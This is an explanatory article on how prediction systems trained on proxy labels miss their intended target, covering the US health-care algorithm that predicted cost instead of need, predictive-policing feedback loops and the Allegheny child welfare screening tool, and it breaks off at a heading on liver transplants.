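# When prediction systems are trained on the wrong target: bias, measurement error or misspecified objective

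## How a prediction system gets its target

A prediction system is a computer program that estimates something unknown about a person or case from recorded facts. Banks use such systems when deciding on loans, hospitals when picking patients for extra care, and judges when deciding whom to detain before trial. Developers usually build them by supervised learning. They gather past cases with recorded outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts a formula, called the model, until its outputs for those cases are close to those outcomes. The organisation then runs the model on new cases.

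Training a prediction system requires a recorded outcome. Often the outcome the organisation wants to know hasn't been recorded, so the developers use a related one. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists common substitutions: loan default for creditworthiness, re-arrest for recidivism, and supervisors' reviews for job performance. A system trained on a substitute can predict it very well and still fail at its intended purpose. The best-documented case is an algorithm that US hospitals used to find the patients with the greatest medical need, although it predicted patients' costs.

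### Five steps from purpose to decision

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) give the example of an employer who wants software to help choose sales staff. With a little detail added, the example has five steps.

1. The target is what the employer wants to know: which applicants would make good sales staff. "Good" may include being personable, and no personnel file has a column for that.
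2. The label is the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. Here the developers take the sales figures of past employees.
3. The loss function is the formula for prediction error that training makes as small as possible. A common choice is squared error: take the gap between predicted and recorded sales, square it, and average over all the past employees.
4. The score is the model's output for a new applicant, here a forecast of that applicant's sales.
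5. The decision rule turns scores into action, for instance "interview the twenty applicants with the highest scores".

The sales figure replaces "good" between the first step and the second, which makes it a proxy label. After that, the procedure no longer uses "good", since the loss, the score and the rule are all based on sales.

Developers accept sales figures as a stand-in because the figures already exist, cover every past employee and cost nothing more to collect, and because good sales staff do on the whole sell more. Recording the target itself can take a lot of money or time, and that burden may fall on other people. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care. One of them, who worked on an online mathematics tutor, had proper test scores for only a small fraction of schools and would not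 have asked for more tests, because each one takes teaching time out of a crowded school calendar.

Later steps can also cause problems. Another of the fifteen had built software that graded essays from one to six. The team first tuned it to the most prominent measure of agreement in the literature. The resulting model almost never gave a six, and some students submitted thirty or more attempts to get one. The team then changed the measure of success but kept the grading scale.

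### What the mismatch does to a prediction

H is the target, Y is the label, and X is the inputs, meaning all the information the model has about a person. In this example, Y is an employee's own recorded sales. H is all the revenue the employee brings in, including sales a colleague makes to customers who came back because of the employee's good service. Both H and Y are measured in thousands of dollars a year so that one can be subtracted from the other. E[Y|X] is the average of Y among people with the same X, and E[H|X] is the average of H among those people.

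Suppose the model's prediction is f(X). Its average squared error on the label splits into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − E[Y|X])²] + E[(E[Y|X] − f(X))²]

The first part is the scatter of sales among people with identical files, and no choice of f alters it. The second part vanishes when f(X) equals E[Y|X]. Training on squared error, given enough data and a flexible enough model, therefore leads to E[Y|X]. The employer wants E[H|X]. The difference between them is

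m(X) = E[H|X] − E[Y|X]

Two applicants, with invented numbers, show the effect:

- Applicant A: expected sales 100, expected worth to the firm 100, so m(X) = 0.
- Applicant B: expected sales 90, expected worth to the firm 110, so m(X) = 20.

A perfect model of sales puts A ahead by ten, and the employer would do better with B by ten. A thousand times as many personnel files would only pin down the 100 and the 90 more exactly. The same split, applied to the error that matters to the employer, shows why:

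E[(H − E[Y|X])²] = E[(H − E[H|X])²] + E[m(X)²]

The first term is the part of a person's worth that cannot be predicted from the file. The second comes entirely from the choice of label, and more data of the same kind or a better fit will not reduce it.

Some mismatches are harmless. If Y differs from H only by random error that averages zero at every value of X, then m(X) is zero. If m(X) is the same for everybody, the ranking doesn't change, so a rule that takes the top twenty picks the same people, though a rule with a fixed cut-off may not. A mismatch does harm when m(X) varies from one kind of person to another. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, call this sort of systematic error label bias and distinguish it from independent noise.

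They also prove that adding inputs can worsen predictions when the labels are biased, contrary to a rule of thumb among developers that more inputs can only help. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed district, and the district has little influence on who commits crimes. The person under heavier policing has probably committed fewer offences for the same number of arrests. That person is more likely to be arrested again but less likely to offend again. Adding the district to the inputs therefore improves the forecast of arrests and worsens the forecast of crime.

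The formula for m(X) can't be used to compute the mismatch, because E[H|X] depends on a quantity that nobody recorded. Where a good measure of the target exists for a few cases, a team can at least compare its stand-in with that measure. The developer of the mathematics tutor used pupils' performance on an early lesson as a stand-in for reading ability, and compared it with test scores in the few schools that had them.

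### Three faults that look alike

When a system disappoints, people tend to call the model inaccurate. That word covers at least three different faults.

A model may predict its label badly. One data scientist whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed wanted to forecast health complications in diabetics and started with cardiovascular disease, but it was hard to predict from the available data. Developers find this problem quickly by holding back part of the data during training, running the model on it, and comparing the predictions with the records. More data or better inputs may fix the problem.

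Records may be labelled wrongly. Another interviewee, a data scientist working on animal diseases, had no coding scheme as mature as that of human medicine and had to write rules to classify dogs' records as diabetic or not. A vet helped to find animals that the rules had misclassified, and they revised the rules twenty or thirty times. The data scientist was content to leave about 10 per cent mislabelled. Someone with the right training can correct such errors by looking more carefully at individual cases.

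The records may also be accurate but measure the wrong quantity. Guerdan and colleagues asked interviewees from health care to imagine a model that predicts patients' "medical acuity", roughly how sick they are, and offered length of hospital stay as one possible label. One interviewee objected that a patient can spend twelve hours in an emergency department for reasons unrelated to illness, such as short staffing or crowding. An audit of the timestamps would find no error in such a case, and a model could predict the length of every stay exactly without distinguishing patients who were very sick from those who were only delayed.

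Testing on held-back data can expose bad prediction, but it doesn't help with wrong records or a wrong quantity. As Passi and Barocas point out, the test cases usually got their labels by the same process as the training cases, so high accuracy shows that the system predicts the label well, not that it predicts the target. Whether someone blames the records or the quantity also depends on what they take the label to be. A police file may be a correct list of arrests but a poor list of crimes, so two people can agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether the data contain errors.

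Faulty samples are a separate problem from wrong targets. One team in the interviews built a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results with good accuracy. But only patients who already looked ill to a doctor had test results, and the team wanted to screen the clinic's general population. The team couldn't solve this problem and dropped the project. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) also lists sampling faults separately from biased outcomes as sources of algorithmic bias.

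### How teams choose a label in practice

Developers notice poor predictions before other faults, and this influences which label they choose. Guerdan and colleagues found that their interviewees weighed five things: validity (whether the label captures the concept), predictive performance, simplicity, the resources a label requires, and how easily its definition transfers to another institution. The interviewees were flexible about validity and often strict about performance. One would go ahead with a project only if the model reached 0.7 on a standard measure of ranking, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The data scientist working with diabetic patients switched from cardiovascular disease to a kidney outcome because it was closely tied to the blood markers already in the data set. Predictions improved, but the choice was not based on whether kidney function was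 the most important complication.

The sample was small, with fifteen people from the researchers' own professional networks. Most of them thought about validity, though they seldom called it that. They were less strict when they judged the stakes to be low. For example, the diabetes project was a demonstration of a method, and its author would have worried more about the switch in a clinical setting.

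Passi and Barocas studied one such choice from inside the company. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company, and they followed a project at a subsidiary that they call CarCorp. CarCorp collects the details of people who need a car loan and have poor credit or little credit history, and sells these "leads" to car dealers. Its managers wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

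The business staff disagreed at first about what made a lead good. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone who could get financing from the particular dealer who received the lead, since dealers differ in whom they accept. The task then became matching people to dealers. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, and the data scientists declared the matching impossible.

The teams fell back on credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions. American law prevented CarCorp from getting exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent. It had only approximate ranges for about a tenth of its leads, and its suppliers defined those ranges differently. The business analysts then simplified the task to sorting people into those above and below 500, because market analysis and, to some extent, word of mouth indicated that a score above 500 greatly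 improved a person's chances.

The project team replaced lead quality with eligibility for finance, then eligibility with dealers' decisions, and finally dealers' decisions with whether a credit score was above a cutoff. Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. Each proxy can add its own mismatch, and in this project each was a reasonable response to a practical obstacle.

The model failed anyway, and through the plainest of the three faults. Many leads had credit scores between 476 and 525, a range that straddles the dividing line, and there the model was at best slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Adding free tax data by postal area did not help. The team considered buying data from a credit bureau but did not, because it could not tell beforehand whether the data would be useful. Two months later the company halted the project. When a business analyst explained the failure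 to the researchers, he talked about how hard it is to tell one low credit score from another and no longer mentioned the quality of leads, the concern that had started the project.

The choice of label would have affected who reached a dealer. Matching would have given most borrowers some chance, whereas the 500 credit-score cutoff would have excluded everyone below it, including people similar to those dealers had financed before. Passi and Barocas decline to say which is fairer. Matching would reproduce any prejudices dealers had shown in the past, and the cutoff might have put people in front of dealers who would otherwise have passed them over. Passi and Barocas report that the teams never openly debated such questions, and that cost and available data determined the choice. Since CarCorp never used the system, the case provides evidence about how labels are chosen, but not about harm.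 Passi and Barocas say they saw similar dynamics in several other projects at the company.

### An older form of the idea

Management scholars knew the pattern long before machine learning was common. The updated version of Steven Kerr's 1975 essay, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), describes an insurance company that wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately. The company measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when they were underpaid but not when they were overpaid, so new clerks soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr partly blames managers' fascination with "objective" criteria and the fact that some parts of a job are easier to see than others. Developers accept proxy labels for similar reasons.

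Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward that looks foolish given only one goal may be sensible given both. Their point also applies to prediction. Before calling a label wrong, we need to know what the organisation wanted, which may have been more than one thing.

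Kerr's clerks changed their behaviour to suit the measure, an effect known as Goodhart's law. A prediction system can go wrong without anyone changing their behaviour. Applicant B loses the job to applicant A even if neither has heard of the model, because m(X) was in the records before anyone had a reason to game them.

Researchers have explained failures of this kind in three main ways. The first is unfairness, and De-Arteaga and colleagues apply it to the health-care algorithm, which treated groups unequally although their members were alike in what matters. The second is measurement error, in which the recorded quantity does not measure the concept that people take it to measure. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) raise this worry about health data in general in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* The third is a misspecified objective, which Rudner and Toner (2021)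 describe in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. The designers wrote down a simplified version of what they wanted, and the system carried it out.

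## The US health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Many American hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complicated health problems. These patients get dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments, and staff who coordinate their treatment across clinics. Hospitals hope to catch problems early, before someone with diabetes or heart failure ends up in an emergency department. Because the programmes are expensive, hospitals can enrol only a few patients, and they use software to find them.

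*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used programs of this kind. By industry estimates, similar tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Outside researchers usually see only a commercial algorithm's outputs, because its maker keeps the rest secret. This team had the inputs, the label, the scores and the patients' later medical records, all from one large academic hospital. None of them took money from the manufacturer, and they had no contact with it until they had finished the analysis.

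### From insurance claims to a place in the programme

The hospital wanted to give places in the programme to the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to estimate because it means comparing how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that patients with the greatest need for care will benefit most, and try to predict need instead. The study took for granted that need was the right target.

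The algorithm's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. The developers excluded race. They trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year, so each score was a forecast of cost, which the hospital used as a forecast of need.

Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for enrolment. For those above the 55th percentile, the hospital gave the primary care doctor information from the patient's health records and claims, and asked the doctor to consider whether the patient would benefit from enrolling.

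The sample covered primary care patients from 2013 to 2015 under risk-based contracts, in which insurers pass some of the financial risk of treatment to the hospital. It included 43,539 patients who described themselves as White and gave no other race or ethnicity, and 6,079 who described themselves as Black. The data covered about 100,000 patient-years. All the patients were insured, 71.2 per cent through commercial policies and the rest through Medicare, the federal scheme mainly for people over 65.

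Cost was an attractive label for several reasons. Obermeyer told Scientific American (*Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*) that it summarises a person's needs efficiently, appears in many data sets and needs no cleaning. The programme was also partly meant to reduce costs, and a hospital that bears financial risk has reason to look for its most expensive patients. The rest of the industry used cost too. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

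Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management saves money mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and that it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital that cared only about money would therefore have reason to predict avoidable spending instead of total spending.

### Equal scores, unequal health

The researchers tested the algorithm's calibration, which means the agreement between scores and outcomes in every group compared. Let R be the score, C the patient's spending in the year the algorithm was predicting, and N the number of active chronic conditions in that year, which was the researchers' main measure of health. A score that is calibrated for both cost and health satisfies two equations at every value of R:

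E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, White]

E[N | R, Black] = E[N | R, White]

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile, where patients automatically became candidates for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3 per cent more than the average of 3.8 among White patients.

A count of conditions doesn't measure their severity, so the researchers also compared laboratory results and blood pressure. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a blood test that reflects sugar levels over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From clinical trials and long-term studies of other patients, the researchers calculated that differences this large imply a difference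 in mortality of 7.6 per cent for blood pressure and 30 per cent for HbA1c.

Black and White patients with the same risk score went on to have roughly similar health-care costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. An audit that checked the algorithm only against the costs it was trained to predict would have found very little wrong.

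Average risk scores would not have raised suspicion. In this sample, the average score for Black patients was at the 52nd percentile, against the 50th for White patients, although Scientific American reported that Black patients tended to receive lower scores. Black patients also cost more on average, $8,442 a year against $7,540. Their scores were low only relative to how ill they were, with an average of 1.90 active conditions against 1.20 for White patients.

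Both results follow from a gap in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients. Some conditions are cheaper to treat than others, so the researchers also held the specific illnesses constant, and a gap of $1,144 remained. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

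To illustrate how this gap affects the scores with invented numbers, suppose the health system spends $2,000 a year per condition on patients in one group and $1,500 on patients in another. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives the same $6,000 score to a patient with three conditions in the first group and a patient with four in the second, so better cost prediction would not separate them. The mismatch m(X) from the previous section was larger for Black patients, and leaving race out of the inputs did not help because the label already contained the difference in spending.

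The study reviews earlier research on possible causes of the spending gap but does not estimate how much each contributes. Even with insurance, patients on low incomes can find it hard to get to a clinic or take time away from work and children. Race can also affect spending more directly. Earlier studies had found that Black patients trust the health-care system less and that doctors perceive them differently, for instance in how much pain they can tolerate. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

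Like cost, the study's measure of health depends partly on how much care patients receive. The researchers counted chronic conditions from diagnosis codes, which patients get only if they see a clinician. Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year against 4.94) although they were sicker. If they also had more undiagnosed illness, the true health gap was wider than the reported one. The laboratory results are a partial check because they don't depend on how a doctor codes a visit, but someone still has to order the test. The study therefore gives good evidence for the direction of the gap but weaker evidence for its exact size.

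### How 17.7 per cent became 46.5 per cent

Black patients made up 11.9 per cent of the study's sample and 17.7 per cent of those above the 97th percentile. The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation of what the second percentage would be if Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally healthy.

In the simulation, the researchers compared a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it, and swapped them if the White patient had fewer chronic conditions. They repeated this until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally healthy, by which point 46.5 per cent of the patients above it were Black. The same procedure raised the Black share at every cut-off above the 50th percentile.

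The 46.5 per cent figure measures how much the original ranking disadvantaged Black patients at the cut-off. A hospital that ranked everyone by predicted illness would not necessarily reach it, because the swaps used the conditions patients turned out to have in the year being predicted, which nobody knows when the scores come out. The swaps also went in one direction only, so a very sick White patient below the cut-off stayed there.

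The paper's abstract describes the change as an increase in the share of Black patients "receiving additional help". But the simulation concerned patients above the automatic cut-off, many of whom never joined the programme. Enrolled patients made up only 1.3 per cent of the observations. The researchers also did not estimate how many people became sicker because they missed out on a place.

### Three labels, one training procedure

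To find out how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method for each and again leaving out race. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers trained the models on two-thirds of the sample and tested them on the rest.

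For each model, the researchers took the patients it ranked at or above the 97th percentile and calculated their share of each outcome. If a model ranked patients at random, that share would be about 3 per cent in each of the first three columns below.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
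|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the predictive performance of the three models as notably similar. The best and worst models differed by at most 4.4 percentage points on any outcome, while the share of Black patients in the top group varied by 12.6 points. The performance gap looks larger in relative terms, since the patients picked by the chronic-conditions model had about 40 per cent more active conditions in total than those picked by the cost model. But the Black share nearly doubled, so the label still affected who got into the top group much more than it affected measured performance.

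The column for avoidable costs matters most to a hospital that wants to prevent emergencies. On that measure, the model trained on chronic conditions scored 18.2 per cent, almost as high as the 18.7 per cent for the model trained on total cost, and it put far more Black patients in the top group. The model trained on avoidable cost scored higher than both. Such a hospital could have stopped using total cost as the training target with little or no loss.

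The cost model in this experiment was a new, local version that does not exactly reproduce the commercial product, which the manufacturer had trained on national data. The commercial model's top group was 17.7 per cent Black, compared with 14.1 per cent for the local one. The three new models differed only in their labels, so the experiment isolates the label's effect.

### How much the doctors corrected

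Doctors also influenced who got a place. They saw extra information about every patient above the 55th percentile of the score, and could have noticed when someone was sicker than the score implied. To see whether they did, the researchers compared actual enrolment with four simulated ways of filling the same number of places.

| How the places are filled | Black patients among those enrolled | Share of all active chronic conditions |
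|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| By predicted chronic conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| By highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| By most predicted chronic conditions | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The second row shows the expected result if doctors had enrolled the same share of patients from each score band but chosen them at random. The programme would have been 18.3 per cent Black, compared with the actual 19.2 per cent. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors redressed a small part of the bias. Even that may overstate the doctors' effect, since the reported P value for the difference is 0.83, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of this size.

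As the third row shows, selecting patients within the same score bands by their predicted number of chronic conditions would have produced a group that was 26.9 per cent Black and had nearly twice as many conditions in total as the patients who actually enrolled.

The comparison does not isolate medical judgement, because enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether the patient lived in a nursing home, and whether the patient had kept the same insurance. The simulations could not include every such factor. Still, although the doctors had the patients' records, the programme's racial make-up stayed close to what the scores alone would have produced. This counts against the idea that a doctor's review will make up for a badly chosen label.

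### The manufacturer repeats the analysis

A study of one hospital may reflect local habits of treatment and billing. After finishing their study, the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data set of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients.

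The researchers and the company then tried to fix the algorithm together. They kept the sample, inputs and training process, but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, from 48,772 conditions to 7,758. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new label included health and the test also measured health. Still, the experiment shows that changing the label was enough to remove most of the measured gap, without any new statistical technique for removing the influence of race.

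The replication makes it unlikely that the finding was peculiar to one hospital. It came from the company that sells the algorithm, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. But the replication covered only people with commercial insurance, and the hospital sample added only Medicare patients. Neither includes uninsured people, for whom the gap between needing care and receiving it may be different. Because the hospital's records are confidential, the researchers published their code with synthetic data that imitate the real records. Others can use these data to check the method, but not the original result.

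### The company's reply and the New York letter

The study did not name the product. Within days, the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of the insurance and health-care company UnitedHealth Group. UnitedHealth said in a public statement that the researchers had confirmed its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". It added that the program uses more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in care for doctors and health systems to address.

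The first part of this reply is correct, since the study found that the scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. But hospitals used the scores to choose patients for extra care, and the criticism was about that use. The second part is, in effect, that people who use the program can look beyond the score. Doctors at the hospital in the study did have other information, but it made little difference to who enrolled.

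New York's financial regulator, Linda Lacewell, and its health commissioner, Howard Zucker, wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive on 25 October 2019, the date of the *Science* issue containing the study. They told the company to investigate and show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory, or stop using it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, they called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not".

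Their description of the software was less precise than the study's. The Star Tribune quotes them as writing that the company relied on past spending to "triage and diagnose current patients", but the algorithm sorted patients for a care programme and did not diagnose them. Their main point, that a score derived from spending favours people who have had better access to care, matches the study's findings. Both press reports appeared soon after the letter, so they do not cover the outcome of the inquiry.

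Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker also took up the matter, writing to the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that runs Medicare and five large health companies, including UnitedHealth (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*). They asked what each was doing about bias in health-care algorithms. Obermeyer later said he believed the letters had a great impact, but he did not name a product that changed as a result.

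### Whether hospitals still use cost-based scores

In their 2019 paper, the researchers said they were working unpaid with the manufacturer and hoped to put an improved label into a future version of the algorithm. One of them, Obermeyer, told a Senate Finance Committee hearing in February 2024 (*Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*) that he and the company's technical teams had rebuilt the algorithm to predict a different outcome, with much less bias. He added that it was "not totally clear" whether the company was selling the new version or the original.

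Obermeyer (2024) was more definite about the wider industry. His written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, stated that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied remained in use, though he said "some" when speaking to the senators. He added that none of the companies had publicly disavowed such algorithms and that he had seen no evidence of anyone withdrawing them. His testimony is informed by work with regulators and companies on the problem, but it is not a survey of what hospitals were using. He also has an interest in the subject as co-founder of a company that tests medical algorithms, a service it offers free with money from foundations.

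Estimates of the number of people affected are even less certain. The 2019 paper estimated that such tools score about 200 million people each year, and Obermeyer told the hearing that cost-predicting algorithms had affected decisions about roughly 150 million. Wyden, who chaired the hearing, suggested that 100 million patients might still be suffering discrimination. Obermeyer replied that he believed the algorithms were still in use but did not confirm the figure, which Wyden then presented to his colleagues as Obermeyer's judgement. All three figures are for people whom such tools score or might affect, and nobody at the hearing said how many patients had lost a place in a programme because the tools predicted cost instead of need.

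Obermeyer also applied the argument to poorer, rural and less-educated patients, saying that they too get less care than they need. The same mechanism would affect any group with such a gap, but the 2019 study measured it only for Black and White patients.

His testimony dates from early 2024, so it does not show how many hospitals rely on cost-based scores in 2026 or whether Optum's current product uses the revised label. Hospitals may find it hard to tell whether even their own software predicts cost, because many developers, according to Obermeyer, describe cost forecasts as measures of "health risks" or "health needs". He asked Congress to require developers to state exactly what their algorithms predict, and to have the predictions tested on independent data, overall and for legally protected groups. Neither step would require a company to reveal how its model works.

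## Policing, child welfare, liver transplants and social media feeds

Spending was a poor label for Black patients' needs because the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. A label can differ from its target for other reasons. Policing software relies on records that depend on where officers patrol. A child welfare tool in Pennsylvania predicts a decision that the authorities themselves make. The UK's system for allocating donated livers counts only the first five years of survival. Social media feeds show people what they will react to, which isn't always what they want to see.

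### Patrols that produce their own records

Place-based predictive policing software forecasts where in a city crime will happen, so that the police can patrol there. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, examined PredPol, which the Los Angeles police and other American forces were using at the time. Its designers assumed that crimes behave like earthquakes: one crime makes others nearby more likely for a while, as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. The forecast rate for district r at time t is

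λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i))

Here μ_r is the district's background rate, and the sum runs over the district's earlier incidents, which occurred at times t_i. θ controls how many further incidents each one tends to trigger, and ω controls how quickly that effect fades.

This formula uses only recorded incidents, so they are the label, while the target is crime. Residents report some incidents, and officers on patrol discover others. A discovered incident enters the records only if an officer was there.

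In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated predictive policing in Oakland, California. They needed an estimate of crime that did not come from the police, so they chose drug offences and used public health data to build a synthetic population of likely drug users. They then ran PredPol on Oakland's police records and simulated extra policing in the places it selected. According to Ensign and colleagues, the forecasts moved far from the estimated pattern of drug crime and kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes these neighbourhoods as predominantly Black.

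Even before any patrols were simulated, police records differed far more between two Oakland districts than estimated drug use did. The district with the most police records had 609 incidents, and another that Ensign and colleagues picked at random had seven, a difference of a factor of 87. Estimated drug use was 3.69 incidents a day in the first district and 2.36 in the second, a difference of a factor of about 1.6.

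Ensign and colleagues used a simple model with one officer and two districts, A and B, to explain how patrols widen such a gap. In the model, an urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, and the starting mix represents past records.

1. Each day the officer draws a ball at random and patrols the district of that colour.
2. An officer who finds a crime there adds another ball of the same colour. If there is no crime to find, the contents stay the same.
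3. The officer puts the drawn ball back, and the next day begins with the new mix.

The share of red balls is both the current estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A tomorrow. The model assumes that nobody is prejudiced or careless and that an officer discovers crime at exactly the district's true rate, which are generous assumptions about the police.

The estimate still goes wrong. If both districts have the same crime rate, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting numbers. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. With Oakland's starting numbers of 609 red balls and seven of the other colour, the share will settle near 99 per cent, even though the districts have equal crime.

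Unequal crime rates produce a more extreme result. Suppose a visit to A turns up a crime 10 per cent of the time and a visit to B 11 per cent. If s is B's current share of the balls, the chance that the next new ball is also B's is

11s / (11s + 10(1 − s))

At s = 50 per cent this is 52.4 per cent, and at 80 per cent it is 81.5 per cent. The result is always a little higher than s, so B's share of patrols tends to rise. Ensign and colleagues prove that it reaches 100 per cent in the long run, even though B has only slightly more crime and its fair share is 52.4 per cent.

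Calls from residents weaken the loop because they come from both districts, wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for the long-run share of patrols when the software uses both residents' reports and incidents that officers discover. With equal weights and the Oakland figures, the busiest district gets about 66 per cent of patrols when paired with the random one. The drug-use estimates would justify 61 per cent, and using discovered incidents alone leads to 100 per cent. Most of the runaway effect therefore comes from discovered incidents. But this calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, and the researchers cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

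Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol in 300 runs of a year each. Its forecasts fluctuated wildly between runs and did not settle on the right ratio. The researchers then added a filter that discards some of the incoming records to cancel out the difference in visits. If the police go to A on 90 per cent of days, the filter discards 90 per cent of the incidents they discover in A and 10 per cent of those they discover in B. The forecasts then stayed near the correct ratio, though they were still noisy. The researchers warn that the filter might not work if officers or residents record crime more fully in one district than in another, because it corrects only for where officers went.

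Both papers rely on simulations, and most of the mathematics concerns two districts. They give good reason to expect a feedback loop wherever a police force retrains its software on what its own patrols find, but they don't measure how far patrols drifted in any real city.

Re-arrest, a common stand-in for reoffending in court software, can also misrepresent who commits crimes. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) cites a large body of research on racial disparities in arrests, even for crimes that racial groups commit at similar rates. According to Coston's *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), Fogliato and colleagues (2021) questioned whether arrest is a valid proxy for offending, since its validity may differ by race. This mismatch can occur without a feedback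 loop, but Ensign and colleagues suspect that court software may have one too, since only people who are released have a chance to reoffend.

### A child's removal from home as a sign of maltreatment

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers take calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide which reports to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives them a risk score for each report. According to Coston and colleagues, call workers want to know how likely it is that the child is in immediate danger, or will suffer long-term neglect if nobody does anything. The tool is trained to predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from home and place them in foster care.

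Agencies always have a record of the children they remove from their homes, but maltreatment often happens out of sight. A removal happens only after someone reports the family, the agency investigates, and officials conclude that the child can't stay. A tool that predicts removals is therefore partly predicting the agency's own choices.

Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, ten of every hundred reported children are being maltreated. The agency already knows many families in the first neighbourhood and investigates eight of the ten cases there, but only four of the ten in the second. Half of these investigations end in removal, so the records show four removals per hundred reported children in the first neighbourhood and two in the second. A model that predicted removals perfectly would rate the first group as twice as risky, although the rate of maltreatment is the same. If call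 workers then sent more investigators to the first neighbourhood and the county later retrained the tool, the new records would seem to confirm the old scores, in the same kind of loop as in policing.

The tool's developers have evidence for their label. Vaithianathan and colleagues, whose study Coston and colleagues describe, compared the scores with hospital records. Children with high removal scores at the time of a report had a higher risk of a later emergency visit or hospital stay for an injury. The developers concluded that placement in foster care was "a reasonable proxy for child harm".

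A hospital visit for an injury does not depend on the agency's decision to remove a child, so the comparison makes it unlikely that the scores reflect only the agency's habits. It is weaker evidence on whether the scores treat families alike, because a score can rise with injuries on average and still overstate the risk for families the agency watches closely. Spending also rises with illness on average but was still a biased label for need. A stronger test would compare injuries between groups of children with equal scores, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with chronic conditions. Hospital records are also incomplete, because neglect often causes no injury that needs treatment.

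Accuracy tests on the same label can't show whether a tool repeats the agency's past mistakes, since a tool that did would score well. Coston retells the example of St George's Medical School, which used an algorithm trained on its earlier admissions decisions. The algorithm screened out women and racial minorities, and the school withdrew it. Coston writes that child welfare tools have come under scrutiny for alleged bias, which raises the question of whether they simply flag families who have more contact with social services. She does not claim that what happened at St George's also happened in Allegheny.

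### Liver transplants and the five-year limit

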